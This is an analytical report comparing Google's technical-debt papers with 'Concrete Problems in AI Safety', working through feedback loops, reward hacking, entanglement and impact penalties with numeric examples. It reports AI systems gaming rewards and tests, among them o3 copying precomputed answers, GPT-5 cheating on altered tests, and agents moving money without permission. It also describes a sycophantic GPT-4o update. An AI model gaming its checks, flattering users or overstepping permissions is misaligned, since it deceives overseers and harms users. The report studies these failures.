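# Machine learning failure as engineers saw it and as "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" saw it

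## Two papers and their lists of failures

In machine learning, a program's behaviour comes from data instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. Such programs fail in their own ways, and in the mid-2010s two groups of researchers drew up lists of these failures. The first group were Google engineers who ran machine learning systems for a living. *Machine Learning: The High Interest Credit Card of Technical Debt*, a workshop paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2014), described what makes these systems expensive to keep running. A year later the same team, with two more members, expanded it into *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015). This report calls the two the debt papers. The second group, Amodei, Olah and colleagues, came from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. Their paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (June 2016), listed five research problems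 about accidents. Although the debt papers are about maintenance and *Concrete Problems* is about harm, some of their entries look very alike.

### Training, objectives and rewards

Google's system for ranking search advertisements is a good first example because seven of the eight people who wrote the 2014 paper also wrote about this system. *Ad Click Prediction* (McMahan, Holt and colleagues, 2013) explains how it works. When someone types a query, the system finds candidate ads whose keywords, chosen by the advertisers, match it. An auction then determines which ads appear, in what order, and what each advertiser pays for a click. The auction needs the advertisers' bids and an estimate of the probability that the person will click on each ad if it appears.

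A model supplies that estimate. It is a formula with a very large number of adjustable values, or weights, and training is the process of adjusting them. Each past showing of an ad serves as one example. It consists of a list *x* of facts about the query and the ad (the features) and a label *y*, which is 1 if the person clicked and 0 if not. The model multiplies each feature by its weight, adds up the results and squeezes the sum into a probability *p* between 0 and 1:

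*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*w·x*))

Training then compares *p* with what happened, by means of a second formula:

loss = −*y* log *p* − (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)

If the model predicts a 0.1 chance of a click, the loss is about 2.3 if the person clicks and about 0.1 if they don't. After each of billions of examples, the training program adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss.

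The loss is the system's objective function, the formal quantity that training maximises or minimises. It is the only part of the designers' purpose that enters the learning process. Here it measures how well the model predicts clicks, not whether an ad was useful to the person who clicked. A click is a proxy, an easily measured stand-in for what the designers want. In the slides for their conference talk, McMahan and colleagues argue that the proxy is sound for search ads because the search engine earns money only when somebody clicks, so it has reason to show relevant ads, and users want to see relevant ads.

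Supervised learning is learning from labelled examples. In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns without labels, by taking actions in an environment and receiving a number, the reward, that scores the result. Training strengthens whatever behaviour brings in the most reward over time, so the reward serves as the objective function. The running example in *Concrete Problems* is a fictional robot that cleans up messes in an office. Its designers might reward it for each mess it clears away, but nobody shows it the correct movement for every situation, so it has to discover by trial which movements clear messes. That sometimes means taking actions whose results it cannot yet predict, which researchers call exploration.

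A trained model is of little use by itself. The ad model also needs a stream of fresh clicks to learn from, computers to retrain it, copies in many data centres to make billions of predictions a day, and people to look after its inputs. A production system is all of this together in live use. In their slides, McMahan and colleagues mention "lots of engineers" working on the input signals, and enough teams using them that Google kept an index of which systems used which signals.

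### The debt papers

The eight authors presented their 2014 paper that December in Montreal, at a software engineering workshop held during NIPS, a leading machine learning conference. A January 2015 news report from KDnuggets, *The High Cost of Maintaining Machine Learning Systems*, rightly called it a position paper. The longer version had ten authors and appeared as a poster at the main conference in 2015.

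Its central metaphor, debt, was already more than twenty years old. In *The WyCash Portfolio Management System*, a report on software for managers of short-term securities, Cunningham (1992) compared shipping first-time code to going into debt. A little debt speeds up the work, provided the programmers soon repay it with a rewrite. If they don't, every minute they spend on "not-quite-right code" counts as interest.

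*Technical Debt* (Fowler, 2019) illustrates the idea with numbers. Suppose a new feature would take four days to build in a tidy program but takes six in a messy one. The two extra days are the interest. Tidying the program would take five days, which is the principal. Tidying first takes longer if the team builds only one feature (nine days against six), but it saves a day if the team builds three (17 against 18). Fowler also notes that the metaphor is imperfect. A bank charges interest as time passes, whereas messy code adds work only when somebody has to change it, so a team can safely leave an ugly but stable program alone.

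Machine learning removes much of that comfort. Sculley and colleagues point out that the outside world is rarely stable, so a model trained on last year's data needs upkeep even if nobody wants a new feature. They also argue that the debt is harder to see because it sits in the whole system rather than in any one piece of code. Ordinary software engineering keeps programs manageable by dividing them into modules, each with a stated job, so that a programmer can change one without disturbing the rest. But engineers turn to machine learning precisely when they cannot specify the desired behaviour without relying on data, so they cannot state a learned module's job exactly enough to keep changes to it from affecting the rest.

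The best-known claim in the 2015 paper is that learning code makes up only a small part of a real machine learning system. The paper's diagram shows it as a small black box in the middle, among much larger boxes for the surrounding infrastructure. According to the text, a mature system "might end up being (at most) 5% machine learning code", and the rest is code that moves data in and out of general-purpose packages. The paper gives no source or line count for this figure, so it is best read as an experienced guess.

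Their main failure modes, each in a line or so, are these:

- Entanglement: changing one input or setting of a model changes the effect of all the others, so nobody can improve one part in isolation. The authors' slogan is "Changing Anything Changes Everything".
- Correction cascades: engineers train a small model to correct an existing one for a slightly different task, then stack another on top, until improving any single layer makes the whole worse.
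- Undeclared consumers: some other system uses a model's output without the model's owners knowing, and suffers when they change the model.
- Unstable data dependencies: an input comes from a system that changes over time. Even a repair to that input can upset a model that had adjusted to the fault.
- Underutilised data dependencies: a model keeps inputs that add almost nothing, and breaks when somebody switches them off at the source.
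- Direct feedback loops: a model influences the choice of the data it will later learn from.
- Hidden feedback loops: two systems affect each other through the world, as when one picks the products on a web page and another picks the reviews beside them.
- Glue code: supporting code piles up around a general-purpose package and ties the system to that package's peculiarities.
- Pipeline jungles: the steps that prepare the data multiply, one addition at a time, into a tangle that is hard to test.
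- Dead experimental codepaths: branches left over from old trials stay in the live program and interact in ways nobody has tested.
- Abstraction debt: the field has no agreed way to describe a model, a prediction or a stream of data, which blurs the lines between components.
- Configuration debt: settings can outnumber the lines of ordinary code, and teams often neither review nor test them.
- Fixed thresholds: an engineer sets by hand the score above which an email counts as spam, and the threshold goes stale when the model learns from new data.
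- Insufficient monitoring: the world changes after launch, and the tests that the system passed beforehand no longer show that it works.

"Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" also briefly mentions other problems, such as untested input data, results that nobody can reproduce, and a team culture that values accuracy gains more than deleting old features. The only entry with a dollar figure is the one on dead codepaths, which cites the trading firm Knight Capital, whose system lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because of obsolete code.

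All of this rests on experience at Google. Sculley and colleagues say they offer no new algorithms, and they thank their colleagues for "accumulated folk wisdom". They did not run experiments, count incidents or compare teams that followed their advice with teams that did not. They also concede that teams have no strict measure of technical debt to track over time. Their testimony is good evidence that these failures happen, even to skilled engineers with ample resources, but much weaker evidence of how often they happen or how much damage they do. It also may not apply to organisations whose systems are very different from a large web company's.

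### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

Amodei and colleagues define an accident as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from the poor design of a real-world AI system. The designer had a task in mind, perhaps only informally, and the system built for it did something harmful and unexpected. Neither a harmless failure nor harm that a criminal deliberately uses the system to cause counts as an accident. They treat misuse, attacks by outsiders, privacy and fairness as related but separate subjects.

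"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorts accidents by where in the design process things went wrong. In the first case, the designer wrote down the wrong objective function, so even a system with unlimited data and perfect training would do harm by maximising it. In the second, the designer knows the right objective, or can at least evaluate it by asking a person, but frequent evaluation is impractical, and the system extrapolates badly from the few evaluations it gets. In the third, the formal objective is correct and a system with perfect beliefs would behave well, but the real system does not, because its training data were too scarce or poorly chosen, or because its model was too simple for the task.

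Five problems fall under these causes, two under the first, one under the second and two under the third:

- Negative side effects (wrong objective): harm to something that the objective function leaves out. The robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- Reward hacking (wrong objective): scoring high on the stated objective in a way that defeats its purpose. Rewarded for an office free of visible messes, the robot disables its own vision.
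- Scalable oversight (objective too costly to evaluate): getting good behaviour when the true objective is too expensive to check often. The robot should throw out sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, but it can only occasionally ask people whether they have lost anything.
- Safe exploration (bad behaviour during learning): learning by trial without actions whose harm is severe or irreversible. The robot may try out ways of mopping, but it must never try a wet mop in an electrical socket.
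- Distributional shift (bad behaviour during learning): a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use. Habits that suit an office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

The label for the third cause, which comes from the paper's abstract, fits safe exploration better than distributional shift, which does damage mostly after training, when the system is used somewhere new. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also first defines accidents to include those that follow from "other machine learning-related implementation errors", but no such category appears among the three causes. Bugs do come up under reward hacking, where an agent may exploit them, but the everyday breakages that fill the debt papers have no heading of their own.

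The list in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* was meant to start a research programme. Much of the public discussion of AI accidents at the time concerned superintelligent machines, which the paper argued invited needless speculation. It focused instead on problems that were "ready for experimentation today". OpenAI's announcement of the paper, *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), noted that many machine learning researchers had wondered how much safety research was possible yet. In Google's announcement, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah (2016) described the five problems as "minor issues today, but important to address for future systems". The paper predicted that they would grow as reinforcement learning spread, agents and their surroundings became more complex, and systems began to act on their own.

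For each problem, Amodei and colleagues review earlier work, suggest approaches and propose experiments. In one, an agent would push a block through a room full of vases, which are rearranged each time, to test whether it learns to avoid breaking them without explicit instruction. In another, an agent would learn to balance a pole on a cart while seeing its reward in only a tenth of its attempts. A speech recogniser trained on a standard set of recordings could also be tested on noisy or accented speech to see whether its confidence falls along with its accuracy. The paper reports no results from these experiments. Its evidence consists of other people's findings, a few of the authors' own observations, such as speech systems that were confidently wrong on noisy recordings, and a good deal of reasoning about a hypothetical robot. Neither paper, then, reports an experiment of its own. The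 Google engineers generalise from failures they experienced but did not measure, while much of *Concrete Problems* concerns failures that its authors expected to matter later.

### Five possible pairs

The two lists suggest five matches, though these are a hypothesis that neither paper proposes. Two of the matches have some support in the texts, since "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" cites the 2014 debt paper when it discusses feedback loops as a form of reward hacking and when it discusses distributional shift. The other three are based only on resemblance.

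The entries also differ in kind. Silent drift is a convenient name for the gradual loss of accuracy, without errors or alarms, that the engineers describe under changes in the external world. They treat monitoring, which means watching a running system for signs that it has stopped working as intended, mainly as a remedy, whereas "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" presents scalable oversight as an unsolved problem. The debt papers mention live experiments only in passing, in their remarks on old experimental code and on adding randomness to break feedback loops. Glue code, pipeline jungles and configuration debt have no counterpart in "Concrete Problems".

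| Failure or practice in production systems | Research problem about accidents | What the two appear to share |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback loops | Reward hacking | A measure of success comes apart from what the designers wanted |
| Entanglement | Negative side effects | A change made for one purpose disturbs things that nobody meant to touch |
| Silent drift | Distributional shift | The data in use no longer resemble the training data, and no error appears |
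| Monitoring | Scalable oversight | People can check only a small part of what the system does |
| Live experiments | Safe exploration | Learning requires trying things out where mistakes have real effects |

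## Feedback loops and reward hacking

A feedback loop forms when a system's outputs change the data it later learns from or the data people use to judge it. Live systems are prone to loops because they affect the people whose behaviour they record. Sculley and colleagues count the result as "analysis debt", because engineers cannot easily predict before release how a model will behave once it starts to shape its own data. Amodei and colleagues classify feedback loops under reward hacking, but whether a loop belongs there depends on how it causes harm.

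### Direct and hidden loops

Direct loops, in which a model helps to choose its own training data, are easy to see in search advertising. The system learns only from the ads it has shown, and it favors ads with high estimated click rates, so it corrects its overestimates but not its underestimates. Suppose a new ad has a true click rate of 5% but gets only 2 clicks in its first 100 showings. The system estimates 2%, stops showing the ad, and so never collects the clicks that would correct the estimate. If the ad had got 9 clicks instead, the system would have kept showing it, and the estimate would have fallen towards 5%.

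Sculley and colleagues say that the correct solution in theory is a bandit algorithm, which by design sometimes chooses options it has little data on. But these algorithms may not scale to the number of options in real problems, so engineers commonly use ordinary supervised learning. They can then limit the effects of the feedback loop by adding some randomness or by preventing the model from influencing part of the data.

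A hidden loop connects two systems, such as one that picks the products on a web page and one that picks the reviews. If engineers improve the product system, visitors click more or less often on the reviews. The review system learns from those clicks and changes the reviews, which affects clicks on the products. The two systems can belong to different companies. Sculley and colleagues imagine two investment firms, each with a model that predicts share prices. A bug in one model changes what its firm buys, which can change how the other firm bids and buys. Direct loops at least pose a statistical problem that researchers may find natural to study, whereas in a hidden loop each team sees only its own system.

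In another example from the 2014 paper, Sculley and colleagues imagine a system that predicts how often readers will click on news headlines, and a separate module that sets the size of the type. If the module starts using the predicted click rate as an input, larger type brings more clicks, more clicks raise the prediction, and a higher prediction brings larger type. Such a system, they suggest, could "gradually and endlessly" enlarge every headline.

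### Six sources of reward hacking

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" introduces reward hacking with an agent that finds a buffer overflow, a common programming error, in the code that computes its reward. The agent can use the error to give itself an enormous score. The designer would call this a bug, but the learning algorithm treats it like any other way of earning reward. The paper also cites an older experiment in which an evolutionary algorithm had to design a circuit that kept time. It produced what was in effect a radio, which picked up regular signals from a nearby computer.

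One might put each such case down to a careless designer. Amodei and colleagues think it more fruitful to look for general causes that make objectives hard to write, and they list six:

- Partially observed goals: the agent cannot perceive the state of the world perfectly, so designers reward what it can perceive. This is how the cleaning robot comes to disable its own vision.
- Complicated systems: the more complex the agent and its options, the likelier it is that some exploit exists, just as longer programs have more bugs.
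- Abstract rewards: a concept such as "clean" may need a learned model to judge it, and learned models have inputs that fool them.
- Goodhart's law: a measure tracks the goal until something optimises it strongly. A robot's use of bleach may be a fair sign of how much it cleans, but if bleach earns reward, the robot can pour it down the drain.
- Feedback loops: part of the objective reinforces itself until it drowns out what the designer meant to measure.
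- Environmental embedding: some physical device has to compute the reward, and an agent with enough freedom of action could tamper with it. If a person supplies the reward, the agent has an incentive to coerce that person.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" treats feedback loops as a special case of Goodhart's law, the principle from economics that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it. In a feedback loop, the metric fails because it amplifies itself. The paper's example is an algorithm that displays popular ads in larger type. An ad that briefly becomes popular is shown more prominently, so it attracts more clicks, and it can end up permanently dominant.

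"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" cites two sources on such loops, the 2014 debt paper and *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012), which analyzes ad placement on Microsoft's search engine Bing. It credits the example of ads in large type to the Bing paper alone. But the Bing paper mainly treats prominence as a matter of position, in the main column or in the sidebar, and the example looks much closer to the growing headlines in the 2014 debt paper.

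Bottou and colleagues describe three feedback loops that run at once. Ad placement determines which data the models learn from. It also affects users, who learn to ignore ads if too many are irrelevant, and advertisers, who adjust their bids according to what their ads earn them.

Their data show how easily the people who run such a system can misread its results. They compared 2,000 result pages on which the top ad had a high estimated click rate (at least 15%) with 2,000 on which it had a lower one. Users clicked on the second ad on 7.5% of the first group of pages and 6.2% of the other, which suggested that a strong top ad helped the ad below it. When the researchers also split the pages by the second ad's own estimated click rate, the result reversed. Where that estimate was low, users clicked on the second ad on 4.8% of pages with a strong top ad and 5.1% of pages with a weak one. Where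 it was high, the rates were 15.6% and 18.1%. The most likely explanation is that people who are searching for something to buy click more on every ad.

A model that took the top ad into account would probably predict clicks more accurately. But it would also lower the estimates for second ads on commercial searches, which would push some of those ads into the sidebar. Bottou and colleagues expected fewer clicks and less money overall. A system can therefore improve at its stated objective while leaving its owner worse off, even when no part of it has searched for a loophole.

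### Two equally good ads

In the large-type example, suppose two ads, A and B, are equally appealing. Users click on each 5% of the time in small type and 10% of the time in large type. The system shows each ad 100 times in small type and then gives large type to whichever has the higher measured click rate.

| | Ad A | Ad B |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 showings | 6 clicks in small type (6%) | 4 clicks in small type (4%) |
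| Next 10,000 showings | about 1,000 clicks in large type | about 500 clicks in small type |
| Measured click rate overall | 1,006 / 10,100, or about 10% | 504 / 10,100, or about 5% |

The initial difference is due to chance. Two identical ads would differ by two or more clicks in about six out of ten such trials. More data would normally correct for this, but here it makes the mistake look certain. The final gap is more than 13 times its standard error, so anyone running a routine statistical test would conclude that A is the better ad.

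If the engineers knew that large type doubles the click rate, they could halve A's figure and see that the ads are equal. But to learn the effect of type size, they would need click rates for the same ad in both sizes, which requires some deliberate random variation in the display.

When the ads are equally good, the search engine loses no clicks from the mistake, although B's owner might object. Suppose instead that B is better, with click rates of 6% in small type and 12% in large, and that A gets the same lucky start. A's measured click rate is then 10% and B's is 6%, so A keeps the large type. For every 100 showings of the pair, the system gets 16 clicks instead of the 17 it would get with B in large type.

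### Does a loop need an optimiser?

The click model predicts clicks on A and B almost perfectly, given how the page displays them. The error comes from a rule that uses click rate as a measure of appeal, even though click rate also depends on type size. Repeatedly basing decisions on a biased measurement is enough to cause this failure, even though nothing in the example searches for an exploit.

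This makes the classification in *Concrete Problems* doubtful. In reward hacking the score is high and the purpose suffers, but the system stuck with 16 clicks scores poorly on its own objective. A system that maximised clicks would give B the large type, which is what the designers want. The paper's own scheme puts accidents with the right objective but misleading data under the third cause, poor training data, rather than the first, a wrong objective. Amodei and colleagues could fairly reply that the objective in their example is the measured popularity of each ad, and that this measure is wrong. But the loop would then be a case of Goodhart's law only in the loose sense that using a measure spoils it, without the strong optimisation of the bleach example.

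Most of the ten remedies that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggests assume an agent that will exploit any weakness in its reward. Two examples are a second agent that looks for undeserved high scores and trip wires that reveal an attempted hack. Neither would help with the click model, which doesn't try to hack its reward. The paper mentions feedback in only one remedy, which is to train the reward function in advance and then freeze it. In the example, freezing the estimates after 100 showings would make A's lucky start permanent. Freezing them would work only if the engineers had first collected plenty of clicks on both ads in the same type.

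Later theory makes it possible to separate the two mechanisms exactly. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. A bank that thinks a borrower is likely to default charges a higher interest rate, and the higher rate makes default more likely. Let θ stand for a model's settings and D(θ) for the data that result when people act on that model's predictions. Retraining picks the settings with the lowest loss on the data that the previous model produced:

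θ(next) = the θ that minimises average loss on D(θ(current))

A model is stable if retraining it on the data it produces gives the same model. It is optimal if no other model would have a lower loss, with each model measured on the data it would produce. Stable and optimal models are the same for ordinary data, which the model does not affect, but they generally differ when predictions are performative, meaning that they change the data.

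Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with biased coins marked *x* = +1 or *x* = −1. The model predicts heads with probability 1/2 + θ*x*, and the true probability is 1/2 + μ*x* + εθ*x*, where ε is the strength of the prediction's influence. If μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, a model trained before anyone acts on its predictions has θ = 0.2 and predicts a 70% chance of heads for coins marked +1. Using the model raises the true probability to 74%. After retraining, the model predicts 74%, and the true probability rises to 74.8%. Repeated retraining converges to θ = μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25, where the predicted and true probabilities are both 75%.

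The optimal model has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), or one third. It predicts an 83.3% chance of heads, although heads come up only 76.7% of the time. Yet its average squared error is lower, at 0.183 against 0.188, because the exaggerated prediction makes the coins more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. This looks much more like reward hacking, since the model improves its score by changing the coins. Ordinary retraining never reaches this model because each round treats the existing data as fixed. Finding it would require comparing models on the data that each one produces.

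The main theorem in the 2020 paper gives conditions under which retraining converges. The loss must be smooth and strongly convex (roughly, shaped like a bowl), and small changes in the model must not change the data too much. If any of them fails, retraining may never converge. Later papers have relaxed these conditions. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey that shares the earlier paper's title, covers models trained partly on their predecessors' output, where retraining converges if the share of generated data is small enough. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) proves that, with suitable normalisation or regularisation, retraining can converge even under strong feedback if the data contain a small, stable signal.

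However, convergence is only slightly reassuring, because the system with two ads has also converged. Once A has the large type, retraining keeps returning 10% for A and 5% for B, and the result would be just as stable with the ads reversed. A change in the data is also not always bad. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) points out that doctors who predict an illness in time hope to prevent it, which would make their prediction false.

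In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) ran experiments to test when a learner starts to exploit its influence on its data. They use "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs. For example, a news recommender judged by how well it predicts clicks can improve by learning what its readers like, or by changing its readership, such as by driving away people whose tastes are hard to predict. The second way is open to any such system, and Krueger and colleagues wanted to know which training methods would lead a system to use it.

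The simplest test has no inputs, and the learner must predict two random quantities that each average zero. The best honest prediction is zero for both. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying at the next step and becomes trivial to predict. The false prediction adds about 0.25 to the average squared error, so it reduces the total error whenever the other quantity's variance is larger than that. Ordinary gradient training, which adjusts the predictions to reduce the current error, passed the test because it did not account for the effect of a false prediction on the next step.

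The researchers then added population-based training, a common way of tuning learning systems. It trains several learners in parallel and, at intervals, replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. This process selects learners by their results, even when those results come partly from the learners' own influence. Adding it could lead to high rates of failure, even though the loss function was unchanged. The results were similar in a second test, in which an agent set to maximize only immediate reward played a game against its own past choices.

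In a simulated news recommender, population-based training also produced earlier, faster and larger drift in users' interests. The researchers had built the possibility of drift into the simulation, so this experiment cannot show how large the effect is on a real site. They also tried moving learners between copies of the environment, so that no learner could benefit from changes it made. This worked in the simple tests but failed in the recommender.

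The coin example and these experiments suggest a better boundary between feedback loops and reward hacking than the one in *Concrete Problems*. A feedback loop needs only a measurement that the system's actions distort. It becomes reward hacking when some process selects for high scores over a period long enough for the distortion to raise them. An engineering team can unintentionally create that process by adding an automatic tuner or by repeatedly keeping whichever version of a model scored best last month.

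### How visible the damage is

Both papers say feedback loops can be hard to notice, though Amodei and colleagues seem more confident that engineers can catch some of them. Sculley and colleagues write that all loops are harder to detect and fix when they work gradually, as they may when engineers update a model infrequently. Amodei and colleagues write that engineers can catch ad systems with "obviously broken feedback loops" in testing, or replace them when results are bad, at the price of "a temporary loss of revenue". They add that such problems often go undetected inside a larger system, and that even in existing systems they can demand substantial engineering work.

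The main difference is the word "obviously". The fault is obvious when every headline on a site keeps growing, but not when a system collects 16 clicks instead of 17. The usual checks would pass that system because its predictions match what users do. Someone would discover the missing click only by trying the other arrangement.

Bing's experience supports the engineers' caution. Bottou and colleagues explain that the search engine serves thousands of pages a second, and each page slightly affects the satisfaction of one user and a few advertisers. These effects take several weeks to become measurable, and a controlled experiment typically took a couple of months. Engineers could easily divide users into groups that saw different versions of the system. Dividing advertisers was harder because many of them compete in each auction, and controlling for both at once was "probably impossible".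 Revenue alone was also a poor guide, because the company could raise it for a while by annoying users and overcharging advertisers.

They proposed getting round this by calculating the effect of a loop without waiting for it. They assume that the market has settled and that each advertiser bids to maximise the value of its clicks minus what it pays for them. The engineers can then make small random changes to the ad scores to estimate roughly what a click is worth to each advertiser. From that they can work out how a slight change to the scoring would shift bids, and how those bids would affect clicks and revenue. The method gives no estimates for advertisers whose ads rarely appear, handles only small changes, and in 2013 did not yet cover users' reactions. It does show that at least a company with Microsoft's traffic and statisticians can clear part of its analysis debt.

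Amodei and colleagues were less worried about ads than about agents that act over longer periods. They argue that an agent that has found an easy source of reward has no reason to give it up, so the fault will not correct itself. The error that keeps an ad in large type will not correct itself either. But the click model does nothing to preserve its error when engineers intervene, whereas an agent that is still optimising the same reward may find another exploit.

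### Language models

Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, later helped to connect feedback loops with reward hacking. *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (2024), by Pan, Jones, Jagadeesan and Steinhardt, studies language models that act, receive the result and act again. The models' weights stay fixed, and the loop runs through the context, the text that a model takes as input.

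In one simulation a model had to make its Twitter posts more engaging and could revise its earlier ones. Over successive rounds the posts became more engaging and also more toxic. In other tests a model acted for a user through software tools and ran into error messages. For instance, a model told to pay a bill from an account without enough money might move money from another account without permission. Pan and colleagues conclude that tests on a fixed set of questions miss such behaviour, because it emerges only after the world has responded to the model's output. These loops contain an optimiser from the start, since the model itself looks for something that works better in each round.

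An update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, fits both descriptions, though not equally well. OpenAI released the update on April 25, 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because it had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), OpenAI explained that the update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and it noted that user ratings can favour agreeable answers. It had not run a test for sycophancy before release.

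This is a very clear example of Goodhart's law. A thumbs-up is a reasonable sign of a helpful answer until training rewards the model for getting one. The evidence for a feedback loop is weaker. All the parts of a loop were in place, since users rated answers, the ratings shaped a new model, and users would then rate the new model's answers. But OpenAI's account covers only about one cycle. The company withdrew the update, so we don't know whether ratings of the sycophantic model would have made its successor worse. OpenAI also published no figures on how much each change contributed.

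Capable models can also hack rewards when nobody is retraining them. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI's o3 hacked rewards in about 30% of its attempts at RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. In one case, o3 was supposed to make a program faster but instead found and returned the correct answer that the scoring software had already computed. On HCAST, a larger and more varied set of software tasks, the rate was 0.7%. METR suggested that the rate was higher on RE-Bench because models could see the code that scored them.

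*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests in programming tasks to contradict the written instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the time on one set of tasks adapted from real software repairs. The researchers designed the tasks to tempt models, so this figure does not estimate how often GPT-5 cheated in ordinary work. Newer models have replaced both o3 and GPT-5. The gap between METR's two figures also suggests that any single rate depends heavily on the tasks and on how much of the scoring a model can see.

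## Entanglement and negative side effects

A system can also go wrong without a feedback loop, when its parts are entangled and engineers change one in a way that affects the others. Whether this is the same problem as the cleaning robot breaking a vase depends on what gets disturbed.

### Changing anything changes everything

Sculley and colleagues apply this slogan to sampling methods and the choice of training data as well as to a model's inputs and settings.

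Two thermometers are enough to show the effect. Suppose the temperature of a room varies around a known average with a variance of 1 (the variance is the average squared distance from the mean). Each thermometer adds its own random error, with variances *v₁* and *v₂*. The best estimate starts from the known average and moves towards each reading according to its weight:

weight of reading *i* = (1/*vᵢ*) / (1 + 1/*v₁* + 1/*v₂*)

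If both error variances are 1, each reading gets a weight of 1/3, and the known average gets the remaining third. If somebody then replaces the first thermometer with one whose error variance is 0.25, the best weights for the readings become 2/3 and 1/6. The second thermometer's weight should halve even though that thermometer works as before.

This change harms nobody, because the better thermometer makes the estimates more accurate even with the old weights, and retraining improves them further. Problems arise when another team silently corrects an input whose fault the model has adapted to, as with the miscalibrated signal in the debt papers. Suppose the first thermometer had always read 3 degrees too high. With a weight of 1/3, it would push every estimate up by 1 degree, so training would teach the model to subtract 1. After the repair, the model would still subtract 1, making its estimates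 1 degree too low.

| Situation | Weights | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Both error variances 1 | 1/3 and 1/3 | 0.33 |
| Better first thermometer, old weights | 1/3 and 1/3 | 0.25 |
| Better first thermometer, after retraining | 2/3 and 1/6 | 0.17 |
| First thermometer 3 degrees too high, model trained on it | 1/3 and 1/3, minus 1 degree | 0.33 |
| The same thermometer repaired, model not retrained | 1/3 and 1/3, minus 1 degree | 1.33 |

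The repair makes the model less accurate than always guessing the average, which would give an error of 1. Retraining would bring the error back down to 0.33, but the model's owners would have to know that something had changed.

One defence that Sculley and colleagues suggest is to train separate models and combine their predictions. This works well when a problem divides naturally into parts. Otherwise it can create a new entanglement, because averaging models helps most when their errors are unrelated. For example, if two models have independent errors, each with a variance of 1, the average of their predictions has an error variance of 0.5. Suppose a new version of the first model lowers its error variance to 0.81, but its errors now have a correlation of 0.5 with the second model's. The error variance of the average rises to about 0.68, so improving one model has made the system worse.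 Their other suggestion is to watch for changes in predictions as they occur, preferably in separate slices of the data.

### Correction cascades and undeclared consumers

Engineers create this kind of dependence deliberately when they build a correction cascade, stacking small models, each for a slightly different task, on top of an existing one. Suppose a click model predicts 4% for ads on phones, where the true rate is 5%, and a correction layer multiplies its output by 1.25. If the original team then fixes its model so that it predicts 5%, the corrected prediction rises to 6.25%. Several such layers can lead to what Sculley and colleagues call an "improvement deadlock". They recommend giving the first model the inputs it needs to tell the cases apart, or else doing the extra work of building a separate model.

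An undeclared consumer is a system that uses a model's output without the knowledge of the model's owners. This can happen when the owners write predictions to a log that other teams can read, since engineers with a deadline tend to use whatever signal is at hand. In the earlier example, the module that set the type size of headlines would be an undeclared consumer if its builders had not told the click model's owners about it. Sculley and colleagues call such dependence "expensive at best and dangerous at worst", since even an improvement to the model can do harm. They propose restricting access to the output or requiring a formal agreement from anyone who uses it.

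### Indifference and the impact penalty

Side effects arise when an objective function covers one task and gives no weight to anything else. Amodei and colleagues imagine a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water stands in the shortest path, the robot will probably knock it over to save even a tiny amount of time, because no amount of damage lowers its reward. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the room contains too many other things to list, such as the walls and the electrical sockets. Amodei and colleagues expect side effects to be harmful on average, since people have usually arranged their surroundings the way they like them.

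They therefore propose penalising change in general. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the resulting objective as

reward − β × *d*(actual state, baseline state)

where *d* measures how far apart the two states are and β sets how much that distance matters. The penalty has to stop an agent from breaking a vase to save time without stopping it from breaking eggs when its task is to make an omelette. Suppose the vase and the eggs each count as a distance of 1, the shortcut past the vase is worth 2 points and the omelette is worth 50. Any β between 2 and 50 gives the right behaviour in both cases. Below 2 the vase breaks, and above 50 there is no omelette.

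Choosing the baseline is harder. The obvious baseline, the state of the world when the agent started, also gives the agent an incentive to prevent changes that it didn't cause. Krakovna and colleagues built a small simulated restaurant in which a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a customer. The agent only had to walk to a goal square, which took the same number of steps whether or not it touched the sushi. With no penalty, it usually left the dish alone and scored 0.8 on a scale where 1 is ideal. With two of the penalties they tested and the starting state as the baseline, it scored 0 because it took the sushi off the belt so that the customer could not eat it.

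The next idea is to compare the world with what it would have been if the agent had never acted. This removes the incentive to interfere with the customer but creates another problem. In a second simulation, a vase was moving towards the end of a belt, where it would fall and break, and the agent was rewarded for lifting it off. The vase would have broken without the agent, so the penalty counted an intact vase as a deviation. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent lifted the vase off, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt. An agent with no penalty scored 0.98 here. In both simulations, a badly chosen baseline was worse than no safety measure.

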